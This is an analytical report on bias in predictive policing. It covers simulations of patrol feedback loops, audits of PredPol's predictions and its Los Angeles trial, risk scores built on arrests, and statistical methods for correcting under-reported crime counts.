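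The study measured accuracy as the share of crimes that the simulated officers detected. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police, and in six it had the smallest gap in police relative to crime. Its advantage shrank over time. The distribution of police between neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer map. On the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking.

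The direction of the racial bias depended on the crimes in the data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over the 300 days when PredPol used aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes, the opposite of the Oakland result. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

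Two assumptions weaken the findings as evidence about under-reporting. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as the complete list of crimes, then assumed that victims in every neighbourhood reported 40% of them. That figure is an average of national reporting rates, weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes. They applied it even to aggravated assaults, although victims report well over half of those to police, according to the national survey. A uniform reporting rate leaves comparisons between neighbourhoods unchanged on average, so any bias in the simulation must have come from the original records, the algorithms and the patrols' discoveries. The results therefore do not show what happens when neighbourhoods report at different rates. The study also measured fairness against recorded crime. If white neighbourhoods in Baltimore report more of their thefts, some of the policing that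 the study counts as proportionate to crime would be over-policing.

The detection rule makes the feedback very strong, because four officers detect 94% of the crimes in a neighbourhood, while crimes in a neighbourhood with no officers go undetected. Patrols rarely come across a burglary in progress, so the feedback in an all-crime database would be much weaker in practice.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation by Chapman and others that isolates the feedback loop. Chapman's team spread crimes evenly and at random over a map and sent patrols to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots had still formed after 48 days, but none formed when the team removed the feedback. The urn model with equal hit rates behaves similarly, because early chance decides where patrols go, and the crimes they record there draw more patrols.

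Brantingham, one of the researchers behind PredPol's algorithm, simulated recording errors by deleting between 2% and 20% of the crimes to imitate downgrading. He found that the model's parameters changed noticeably only when downgrading was substantial. He counted a change as noticeable if it exceeded one standard deviation, but smaller changes could still affect patrols. In the two-district example, if officers in B downgraded a further 10% of the burglaries they now record, A's share of the patrols would rise from 56% to 59%.

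### If patrols prevent crime

None of the simulations allows patrols to prevent crime, although prevention is the reason police departments send them. The main assumptions are:

| Simulation | Patrols add records | Patrols reduce crime | Reporting by victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland, first run | No | No | Not modelled |
| Oakland, second run | Yes, 20% more | No | Not modelled |
| Urn, basic version | Yes, all of them | No | None |
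| Bogotá | No | No | 13% to 33%, by district |
| Baltimore | Yes, 50% chance per officer | No | 0% or 40% everywhere |

Deterrence changes the urn model's results most. If patrols reduce crime in East, they also reduce East's hit rate, which slows the growth of East's records. Suppose that crime in a district would fall by 20% if it had every patrol, and by proportionally less if it had only some. With starting hit rates of 11% and 10%, East's share of patrols stops rising at 71%, where both hit rates are about 9.4%. East's share stops short of 100% whenever a full concentration of patrols would cut crime by more than about 9%. But 71% is still far more than the 52.4% that East's underlying crime would justify, so deterrence limits the bias in patrols without removing it.

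Deterrence has little effect on the error in victim-reported data. Suppose that each tenth of the patrol force assigned to a district cuts its burglaries by 5%, and that districts A and B would have 1,000 and 1,500 burglaries without patrols. A department that follows its records would settle at 55% of patrols in A, compared with 42% if it could see every burglary.

More patrols can also lead people to report more. Levitt's median estimate was that 10% more officers raise recorded crime by a little over 1%. If that city-level estimate also held for districts, A's share would rise from 56% to 57%. Deterrence and extra reporting each move A's share by at most about 1.5 percentage points, while the difference in the share of crimes recorded moves it by 16. For burglary, an evaluator should therefore worry more about who reports than about feedback.

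Akpinar and colleagues describe a different danger. If patrols deter crime, recorded crime falls where they are, and a model that doesn't account for patrols will send them elsewhere. Field trials have given mixed results on how much patrols at predicted locations deter crime, so it is not yet clear which version of the simulations is closest to a real department.

### Scores for people instead of places

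Courts use a related kind of model, called a risk assessment instrument, to estimate the chance that a person will offend again. Its developers have no record of reoffending, so they use re-arrest instead. An arrest can be missing for all the reasons a crime record can, and also because the police never identified or caught the offender.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, measured how much difference this makes for four instruments in use. They scored 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas, and matched Black and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest history. The Black people's scores were 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on a 100-point scale.

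The researchers then estimated how many offences had not led to arrest. For each group, they divided the number of arrests by the share of offences that lead to arrest, which they took from the national victim and drug surveys. They assigned the extra offences to individuals at random, giving more to people with more arrests for the same kind of offence. When they matched people on this fuller record, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

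The gap grows because equal arrest records can hide unequal offending. In an earlier poster of the work, *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) estimated that police arrest Black men over 30 about 2.5 times as often as white men of that age for drug and drink-driving offences. Suppose police arrest one man for 5% of his drug offences and another for 2%. After 100 offences each, the first has five arrests and the second has two, so an instrument that counts arrests rates the first as higher risk. If both have two arrests, the instrument rates them the same, although the first has probably committed about 40 offences and the second about 100.

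The size of the gap depends on assumptions that the researchers couldn't check, such as how closely unseen offences track past arrests, and on national arrest rates that may not hold in Harris County. When they varied these assumptions, a substantial gap between Black and white people remained. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate arrest rates for Hispanic offenders.

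Many researchers have considered arrests for violence a safer measure because officers have less discretion over whether to arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to NIBRS between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders in the same state. Arrest rates for robbery and assault were generally higher for white offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs.

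Most of that difference came from lower arrest rates in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. In either case, a score trained on arrests would understate the risk of violence in those places, and a single correction factor for race would make the score better for one kind of offence but worse for another. NIBRS alone can't supply the right factors. It contains only incidents that police knew about, so its arrest rates are higher than the true share of offenders who are arrested.

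## Deployed systems: what audits of predictive policing found

In simulations, a model trained on incomplete records sends patrols to the wrong places, and a feedback loop can then make the error grow. To check whether software misdirects patrols in a real city, an auditor needs its predictions and a measure of how much crime took place. To check for a feedback loop, the auditor also needs a log of where officers went and what they recorded there.

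Outsiders rarely have the data they need to audit these systems. Vendors keep their predictions private, most departments refuse to release patrol logs, and officers may ignore the software. None of the best-known audits measured the share of crime that police recorded, p, in the areas a system covered. Instead, they compared the predictions with census data, later crime reports, arrests or court findings.

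### PredPol's leaked predictions

In 2020 reporters found predictions made by the company PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) in cloud storage that had no password and was linked from the Los Angeles police website. The Markup and Gizmodo, a technology news site, analysed 5.9 million of these predictions, made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021. Each prediction marked a box of about 500 by 500 feet for officers to patrol during a given shift.

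The reporters matched the boxes to census block groups, which averaged 1,600 residents in these places. They then compared the 5% of block groups with the most predictions with the jurisdiction as a whole. The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where a group made up a larger share of residents or households in the most-targeted areas than overall:

| Group | Jurisdictions where over-represented |
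|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| Asian residents | 13 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households with less than $45,000 a year | 27 |
| Households with more than $200,000 a year | 8 |

If the predictions were unrelated to who lived where, each group would be over-represented in very roughly half of the jurisdictions, or 19. White residents were over-represented in far fewer, and Latino residents in close to that number. The Markup's headline figure is that Black or Latino residents were over-represented in 32 jurisdictions. If a jurisdiction counted when either group was over-represented, chance alone would give about 28, so the separate counts for each group are better evidence. The link between race and predictions was also fairly weak within a typical city. The median rank correlation between a block group's predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and the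 correlation with its white population was −0.26.

Block groups are much larger than the prediction boxes, so analysing the predictions by block group can hide a pattern or create a false one. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks and sports fields, and the analysis attributed them to the richer, whiter residents nearby. But in 36 of 46 mostly white block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census, the predictions clustered on blocks with more Black or Latino residents.

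In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex called Buena Vista, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. The software flags only the top-ranked boxes, so a place that is always slightly above the cut-off gets a prediction every day, while one always slightly below it gets none. Buena Vista could therefore get 19 times as many predictions without having 19 times as much recorded crime, and a modest difference in reporting could produce a large difference in predictions.

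### The company's explanation

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told the reporters that some areas received more boxes because the people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". That could mean they suffered more crime (a higher N) or reported a larger share of it (a higher r).

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) also quotes MacDonald's argument that the data are unbiased because they come from victims, who are likely to file a report if someone burgles their house or steals their car. The national victim survey supports the claim about reporting for car theft but not for burglary, most of which goes unreported.

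Police and outside experts told the reporters that departments fed the software crimes reported by officers as well as by the public. Elgin's deputy police chief said that the algorithm used 911 calls and incidents that led to arrests at Buena Vista, including arrests for trespassing. PredPol had long told critics that it did not use drug offences, but four departments used it to predict them. One of these, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions. MacDonald said that the company advised customers against this but left the choice to them. Piscataway's police chief did not remember any such advice.

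The company's founders had themselves estimated in 2018 that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also designed a version that spread patrols more evenly, but its predictions matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald declined to adopt it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". The test used only reported crime, so it can't show whether the new version was worse at predicting crime in general or only reported crime.

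### More crime or more reports

The Markup argued that uneven reporting would skew the predictions, since federal surveys had found that white and wealthier victims of violence reported it less often than Black and poorer victims. The journalist Singal (2022) replied in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that the differences in reporting are tiny compared with the differences in crime itself. Singal pointed out that Black Americans were more than twice as likely as white Americans to suffer a completed violent crime in 2008, and about six times as likely to be murdered between 1980 and 2008.

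By Singal's figures, Black people suffered 2.2 times as many completed violent crimes per head as white people. In 2006 to 2010, victims or others reported 54% of violent crimes against Black people and 46% of those against white people. Police would then have heard of roughly 2.6 times as many violent crimes per head against Black people (2.2 × 54/46). On these numbers, The Markup was right about the direction of the distortion, but most of the gap in reported violence came from a real gap in victimisation.

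National averages, however, cannot settle the question for a particular city. The survey's reporting rates for Black and white victims were nearly equal in 2024, but two housing estates with similar residents may differ in ways that national figures don't show. Singal's comparison also covers only violence, while many departments used PredPol for burglary and car crime.

Singal also objected to the word "targeted" because it implies that patrols harm the people who live near them. In a Gallup poll from the summer of 2020, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. If patrols protect people, uneven reporting most hurts residents whose streets never appear on the map because few of their neighbours call the police.

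### Whether officers followed the predictions

The feedback loop depends on officers going where the software sends them. In all 11 departments that gave the reporters usable arrest records, the block groups the software targeted most had more arrests per capita than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, their arrest rate was nearly seven times the jurisdiction's. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would higher crime in those places or patrol habits that predated the software.

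Comparing days is more informative. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. If the predictions had brought in officers who then found crimes, the rates should have been higher on prediction days.

Many officers probably never acted on the predictions. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had not passed them on to individual officers. In Los Angeles, officers spent less than a minute in most of the predicted locations, according to logs reviewed by the police commission's inspector general. The software can't have caused a feedback loop where officers ignored its predictions, but patrols based on the same past records could still have sustained one.

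### Checking predictions against later reports

Singal also complained that the reporters had not tested whether the predictions were right, which they could not do without patrol logs. If officers visit a box and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the officers may have prevented the crime.

Plainfield, New Jersey, later made a test possible because its police had bought the software and hardly used it. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018. Officers were inside a predicted box at the predicted time in only 129 cases, and the reporters left those out. They counted a prediction as correct if police later received a report of that type of crime, in that place, during that shift:

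| Predicted crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Reported crimes that matched a prediction | Predictions that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1 |

The last column understates how well the software performed. With 139 robberies and assaults and 5,722 predictions, even perfect software could have been right only about 2.4% of the time, or 4% allowing for overlapping boxes. A fairer measure is the share of reported crimes that were correctly predicted, which was 14% for robbery and assault and 7% for burglary.

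Boxes placed at random would have caught fewer crimes. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and each prediction lasted just under 12 hours, so about ten robbery and assault boxes were active at any time. Those boxes covered about 2% of the city, and the burglary boxes covered nearly 4%. The software did about seven times as well as chance for robbery and assault and twice as well for burglary. The Markup called it slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is fair for burglary but harsh for violence. The burglary figure may be too low, since many victims do not know what time the burglary happened. But officers who know a town probably do better than chance too. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from training and experience. Police in West Springfield did not renew their contract because they saw no need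 to pay for information they already had.

The Markup acknowledged that its test, like the software, relied on reported crime. If police heard of only half of Plainfield's robberies and assaults, and the unreported half fell inside the predicted boxes as often as the reported half, the boxes would still have contained 14% of all these crimes. But the software learned from earlier reports, so its boxes were probably concentrated on streets where people call the police. If, at the same reporting rate, unreported crimes fell inside the boxes half as often as reported ones, the share would drop to about 11%. The national victim survey has too few respondents in a city of Plainfield's size to show which figure is closer to the truth.

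### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests during a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 to test for the kind of bias that critics feared. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders of PredPol.

Every day, officers in each division received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from the division's own crime analyst, and officers did not know which they had. These are the arrests inside the boxes, with the North Hollywood figures for the algorithm scaled up to match the number of analyst days:

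| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Black share, analyst's boxes (%) | Black share, algorithm's boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6 | 15 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26 | 26 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70 | 76 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the racial mix of arrests, either inside the boxes or across whole divisions. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on the algorithm's days, but reported crime inside them was also about twice as high or higher. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

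The samples inside the boxes were too small to rule out a sizeable bias. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests was 6 percentage points higher with the algorithm (95% confidence interval from about −4 to 17). The division-wide figures are more precise but less relevant, because only 3% of arrests on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's days were made inside the boxes.

The analysts' maps are also not a neutral standard, because the analysts worked from the same police records as the algorithm. If those records leave out more crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, both sets of boxes would be skewed and the trial would show no difference. The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop, because whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day went into the database that the analysts used too. A loop that built up over months would have affected both sets of boxes.

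Another weakness is that the comparison of arrests with crimes counts only crimes reported to the police. If residents near the algorithm's boxes reported a larger share of crimes than residents near the analysts' boxes, arrests per actual crime would have risen even though arrests per reported crime did not. The study also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to software like that in the trial, which used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. They write that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds in arrests, or offences that officers choose whether to pursue. The four departments that predicted drug crime did this a few years later.

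The trial's main paper, from 2015, reported that at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. The difference was not statistically significant. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The Los Angeles figures cover only reported crime, so if the extra patrols also made residents more likely to report crime, the true fall was larger.

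### Records from unlawful policing

Police records can also contain crimes that never happened. In the notation used here, a database holds R = p × N + F entries, where F is the number of false ones. If officers in two districts each record 100 real drug offences, and officers in the second also plant drugs on 25 innocent people, a model trained on these records will estimate 25% more drug crime in the second district.

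Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing software while under government investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the software.

The evidence differs among the paper's three most detailed case studies. In Chicago, tainted records went directly into the city's system. In New Orleans, the paper found an extremely high risk that such records had entered the system or could have. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the authorities had disclosed too little about their systems for anyone to tell. The paper therefore shows that the software was exposed to tainted records, but not how much they changed its predictions.

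Richardson and colleagues also argue that reform leaves the old records in place. A court order to stop unlawful searches doesn't require a department to remove the records those searches produced, and the software may keep learning from them. Baltimore's police came under a court-supervised agreement in 2017 after federal investigators found unconstitutional practices. The Baltimore patrol simulation treated the city's records from around that time as a complete list of crimes.

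Some vendors leave arrests and stops out of their data because these records depend most on officers' choices. This removes much of the bias those choices introduce, but it does not restore crimes that are missing because commanders talked victims out of filing complaints, as retired officers described in New York. Richardson and colleagues found few efforts by police or vendors to measure either problem.

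### Using a prediction model to audit the police

Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago built a model in 2022 and offered it partly as a tool for exposing bias. It forecasts recorded violent and property crime about a week ahead and models arrests separately. In a University of Chicago press release, Chattopadhyay, one of the developers, called it a "digital twin" of a city, in which users can simulate a rise in crime in one area and see what happens.

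When the researchers simulated a rise in crime, arrests went up in wealthier neighbourhoods but went down in poorer ones, with no matching fall in crime there. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) report in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* that the developers blamed limited police resources and a preference for wealthier areas, and suggested sending patrols where the need was greater.

This result shows how the model responds to a hypothetical rise in crime, and police might respond differently. It also depends on recorded crime. Suppose police record 60% of crimes in a wealthy district and 40% in a poor one, and make an arrest for 10% of the recorded crimes in both. Comparing arrests with records would suggest equal treatment, but police would make an arrest for 6% of all crimes in the wealthy district and 4% in the poor one. If residents of the poor district reported a larger share of crimes than residents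 of the wealthy one, the error would be in the opposite direction. The developers acknowledged biases in the records that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls can reliably erase".

The Chicago result is consistent with the PredPol audit, where the software sent more patrols to poorer areas, because a poor neighbourhood can have many patrols and still see few arrests for the crimes its residents report. A researcher whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed described such communities as "both over- and under-policed at the same time".

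Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly in the Chicago area, from community organisations, universities and the public sector. The interviewees drew conflicting conclusions from the claim that the model had revealed bias. One police officer wanted to use the model and denied any bias, saying that the police go where the data show crime. Some researchers thought that police should be allocated more evenly, which could mean more officers in poor neighbourhoods. A member of an organisation for people returning from prison wanted no such software at all, arguing that nothing trained on police records could be neutral. One of the model's developers did not want police to use it directly to allocate patrols.

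Only eight of the 18 interviewees had direct experience or knowledge of the model, and 44 other people did not take part, so the interviews can't show how common each view is. But they suggest that better evidence about bias in police records would not end the argument. The officer who wanted the software and the campaigner who wanted to ban it disagreed about whether more police make a neighbourhood safer, and measuring the share of crime that gets recorded would not answer that.

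### After PredPol

By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 departments in the PredPol analysis were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. The Los Angeles police, who had helped develop it, dropped it in 2020, citing their budget. Their inspector general had been unable to determine whether it worked. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023.

Much of Geolitica's business moved to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors and had earlier bought PredPol's rival HunchLab. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product of its own. A senior executive told The Markup that SoundThinking had not bought the source code for Geolitica's prediction model. Plainfield's accuracy figures therefore can't be applied to SoundThinking's product, but unreported crime remains a problem for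 any product that learns from police records.

Before the sale, HunchLab's creator, Robert Cheetham, tried to prevent a vicious cycle by evening out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods. This limits how many patrols one place can receive, but it does not correct for differences in crime reporting between neighbourhoods, so a street with many unreported burglaries may still rank too low.

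Most police departments in the United States already use hot spot policing, and a map that an analyst draws from recorded crime has the same gaps as a commercial forecast. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, expected forecasting to continue under other names inside the larger data platforms that technology companies sell to police. He thought this would make it harder for journalists and researchers to examine.

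## Correction methods: what can be repaired and how it was tested

The number of crimes in police records equals the true number of crimes multiplied by the share recorded, and analysis of the records alone cannot separate these two factors. District A's 540 burglary records are equally consistent with 1,000 burglaries with 54% recorded and 2,000 burglaries with 27% recorded.

The scatter in the yearly counts does not separate the number of burglaries from the share recorded either. Suppose burglaries arise at random around a steady yearly average λ, and each has the same chance p of reaching the database. The recorded counts then follow a Poisson distribution with mean pλ. If that mean is 540, the standard deviation is the square root of 540, about 23, whatever the values of λ and p. More years of data would estimate the mean more precisely but would not separate λ from p. Statisticians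 call this an identification problem. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the same difficulty for injuries and birth defects, where many events with a low reporting rate look like few events with a high one.

Patterns over time are of little use for detecting under-recorded crime. Suppose each crime in one week leads to another the next week with probability 0.6, and police record half of all crimes. The correlation between weekly counts would be 0.30 for weeks one apart and 0.18 for weeks two apart. If the same kind of process were fully recorded, a correlation of 0.30 at one week would fall to 0.09 at two, so the slower decline would reveal the missing half. But *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) showed that fully reported events produce the same slow decline when their influence fades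 gradually, as PredPol's formula assumes for crime.

Every correction therefore brings in something from outside the records, or assumes it:

| Method | What separates true crime from recording |
|---|---|
| Survey weighting | Reporting rates from interviews with victims |
| Bayesian count models | A prior estimate of the recorded share, or some areas with complete counts |
| Overlapping lists | A second list of the same events, and the assumption that the lists are independent |
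| Repeat reports | Several reports of one event, and the assumption that callers act independently |
| Smoothing between areas | The assumption that similar areas report alike |
| Neural network with a reporting branch | The choice of variables that affect reporting |

### Dividing by a survey rate

The simplest correction divides the recorded count by the reporting rate and the recording rate:

estimated N = R / (r × q)

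Suppose a city's police record 4,000 burglaries in a year, and an audit finds a recording rate of 90%, with a margin of 5 points. The 2024 victim survey gives a reporting rate of 40.7%, with a margin of 5.9 points. The estimated total is 4,000 / (0.407 × 0.90), or about 10,900 burglaries. Combining the two margins gives a 95% range of about 9,300 to 12,800, and nearly all of that width comes from the survey.

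The range covers only sampling error. It also depends on the untested assumption that the city's residents report burglaries at the national rate. The estimate is still better than 4,000 for measuring how much burglary there is or comparing it with vehicle theft.

This correction doesn't improve a comparison of districts, because multiplying both counts by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. In the invented districts A and B, the same two rates turn 540 and 420 records into about 1,470 and 1,150 burglaries. The total of 2,620 is within 5% of the true 2,500, but A still appears to have 29% more burglary than B, when B actually has 50% more than A.

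Correcting the comparison between districts would require a reporting rate for each one, but the US survey publishes rates only for the nation and for urban, suburban and rural areas, as Akpinar and colleagues point out. Its sample is too small for district estimates. Measuring a reporting rate near 40% to within 5 points requires about 370 victims. At the national rate of 12 burglaries per 1,000 households a year, finding that many would mean interviewing about 31,000 households in every district, while the survey samples about 150,000 in the whole country.

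Researchers can get more from a survey by modelling who reports. *Underreporting of Intimate Partner Violence in Brazil* (2025) uses two linked equations, one for whether a woman suffers violence and one for whether she reports it. Estimating them separately could give misleading results, because reporting is observed only among victims and unmeasured traits may affect both violence and reporting. An analyst could combine such estimates with a district's census profile to predict its reporting rate, but the prediction would miss anything particular to the district, such as a history of bad relations with the police.

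Corrected counts are also unreliable for small areas, even when the local recording rate is known exactly. If a grid cell has two burglaries in a month and police record 20% of burglaries there, the database shows none 64% of the time, and dividing zero by 0.2 still gives zero. If police record one of the two, the corrected count is five. This probably helps to explain why dividing forecasts by the true reporting rates only partly repaired the hot spot maps in the Bogotá simulation.

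### Count models with a prior

Bayesian models treat the true count as an unknown quantity and estimate it along with its uncertainty. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, set out the usual form. In the notation used here:

- N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, where log λ = a + b × x
- R follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability p, where log(p / (1 − p)) = c + d × w

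The variables x affect how many events happen, and the variables w affect how many are recorded. The data provide a good deal of information about b and d, the effects of these variables, if each variable is in the right equation. They can't determine the constants a and c, because raising one and lowering the other leaves the expected number of records almost unchanged.

Stoner and colleagues applied the model to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. They constrained c with a prior, a probability distribution representing what researchers believe before they see the data. World Health Organization studies had estimated the national detection rate at 84% to 91%, so Stoner and colleagues centred the prior on 88% and deliberately made it wide, from about 70% to 96%. Regions where few patients started treatment within a day had about two thirds of the reporting probability of regions where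 nearly all did.

They also tested the method on simulated data with known true counts. The model's uncertainty ranges remained reliable when the prior was somewhat wrong, as long as the prior was not also narrow. Complete counts for some of the areas reduced the errors more than a tighter prior did. This supports spending money on a validated subsample of crime data, though complete counts hardly exist for crimes other than homicide.

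*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) applied the approach to data closer to police data. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them, and the total rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. Bradshaw and Blei used 11,369 yearly records from 1,973 colleges. They took their priors from the national victim survey, centring the reporting rate on 22% and incidence on 4.1 assaults per 1,000 people a year.

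The model estimated that the reporting rate rose from 17.3% in 2014 to 24.2% in 2018, while incidence stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000. If these estimates are right, students reported a larger share of assaults and the number of assaults hardly changed.

That conclusion depends heavily on the priors, which let a college's reporting rate vary by about 40% from one year to the next but its true rate of assault by only about 10%. The model therefore attributes most of any unexplained rise in reports to higher reporting rates, whatever the real cause. Bradshaw and Blei reran the analysis assuming that true reporting rates were 10% to 75% below the survey's, and the trend remained. But those runs changed the assumed level of reporting, and the result depends at least as much on how much the model lets each rate vary from year to year.

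They also held back a fifth of the records and checked the model's predictions against them. About 42% of these records showed no assaults, within the predicted range of 38% to 44%. This tests how well the model predicts reports, but a model with twice the incidence and half the reporting rate would do about equally well.

The independence assumption matters for crime too. At the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, 104 of the 119 assaults reported in 2017 involved the same victim and offender, and Bradshaw and Blei counted those 104 as one. In simulations where reports came in clusters, the model overestimated the number of assaults. Partner violence often consists of many incidents that a victim reports together or not at all, so the same error would probably affect a model of domestic abuse.

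### Two lists, or two callers

Police counts can also be corrected using a second list that covers some of the same events. The standard method for two lists is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish. Suppose a hospital treats 300 assault victims, the police have 200 on record, and 80 people are on both lists. The police have recorded 80 of the hospital's 300 patients, or 27%. If they have recorded the same share of all victims, the total is 200 / (80/300), or 750.

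The calculation fails if being on one list changes the chance of being on the other. If ambulance crews alerted the police, more names would appear on both lists, and at 120 shared names the estimate falls to 500. People who avoid all officials would also make the estimate too low, because they are missing from both lists.

Road safety researchers have used linked records for decades. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash narratives for harm to pregnant women, cites a French study that linked records for 59,714 casualties and put the share known to police at 37.7%. In New Zealand, police recorded fewer than two thirds of vehicle occupants who went to hospital after a crash, and the share varied with age and the severity of the injury. Crashes are public and often involve insurers, so there is little reason to expect police records of assaults to be more complete.

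Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeat reports within a single list. They studied complaints to city agencies about problems like fallen trees, which several passers-by may report. They took the first report as proof that a problem existed and used any later ones to estimate how often people report problems of that kind.

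They estimate the reporting rate by dividing the number of repeat reports by the time during which people could have made them. Suppose ten fallen trees stay on the street for a combined 100 days after their first reports, and residents send 20 more reports in that time. The rate is 0.2 reports a day, so a new fallen tree waits five days on average for its first report. If each tree stays on the street for ten days in total, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 10), or 86%. At a rate of 0.05 a day, the chance would be 39%.

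The observation period must start after the first report, because every problem in the data has at least one report and counting it would exaggerate the reporting rate. The period ends when an inspector arrives or after a fixed time. Inspectors may come sooner when many people complain, but Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate remains valid as long as the end time depends on residents' behaviour only through the reports already made.

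Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. Residents of Manhattan reported hazards after about 2.2 days and residents of Queens after 4.3, for trees in the same condition with the same risk score. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, though each link was modest. Some of the social patterns differed in Chicago. Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates against storms, where they knew roughly when the trees had come down. Few of the other methods have been tested against real events in this way.

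Liu and colleagues suggest the method could also be applied to emergency calls about incidents with several independent witnesses, such as a street fight or gunfire. It can't help with burglary, which usually only one household knows about, or with violence that happens in private.

Even gunfire is a hard case, because a shot is over in a second and new witnesses can't come across it later. Neighbours may also not call because they assume someone else has. Ang and colleagues found about one call about gunfire for each detected shot in their 13 cities. At that rate, about 63% of shots would draw at least one call if callers acted independently, but Carr and Doleac found a call for only 12% of detected incidents in Washington and Oakland. The cities, years and matching rules differ, but a gap that wide suggests that calls cluster around a few incidents. The method would also require dispatchers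 to log repeat calls as repeats without merging separate events.

### Borrowing from similar areas

Some researchers assume that neighbouring or similar areas report crime at similar rates. Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, estimate each area's true crime count and the share of those crimes that was recorded, so that the two multiply to roughly the observed count. They look for estimates in which the recorded share changes little between linked areas and the logarithm of the true count follows a regression on local characteristics.

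In one simulation run with 50 areas, the method's estimates of the unreported share were off by 2.4 percentage points on average and 7.3 at worst. The researchers generated the data from the method's own assumptions, so the result shows that the calculation works when those assumptions are true.

One of those assumptions is that the regression for true crime has no constant term. Without this assumption, the answer is not unique. The method therefore counts any constant needed to fit the data as under-reporting. Measuring education as the distance from the city average instead of as a percentage would change the constant, and with it the estimated dark figure, even though nothing in the city had changed.

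The researchers then applied the method to about 580,000 emergency calls from 2019 in Atlanta's 78 police beats. Its estimates of under-reporting were lowest downtown, in midtown and in other prosperous districts. They took this as support for the method because it matched their expectations, but the test is weak, since reporting does not rise steadily with income in the US victim survey.

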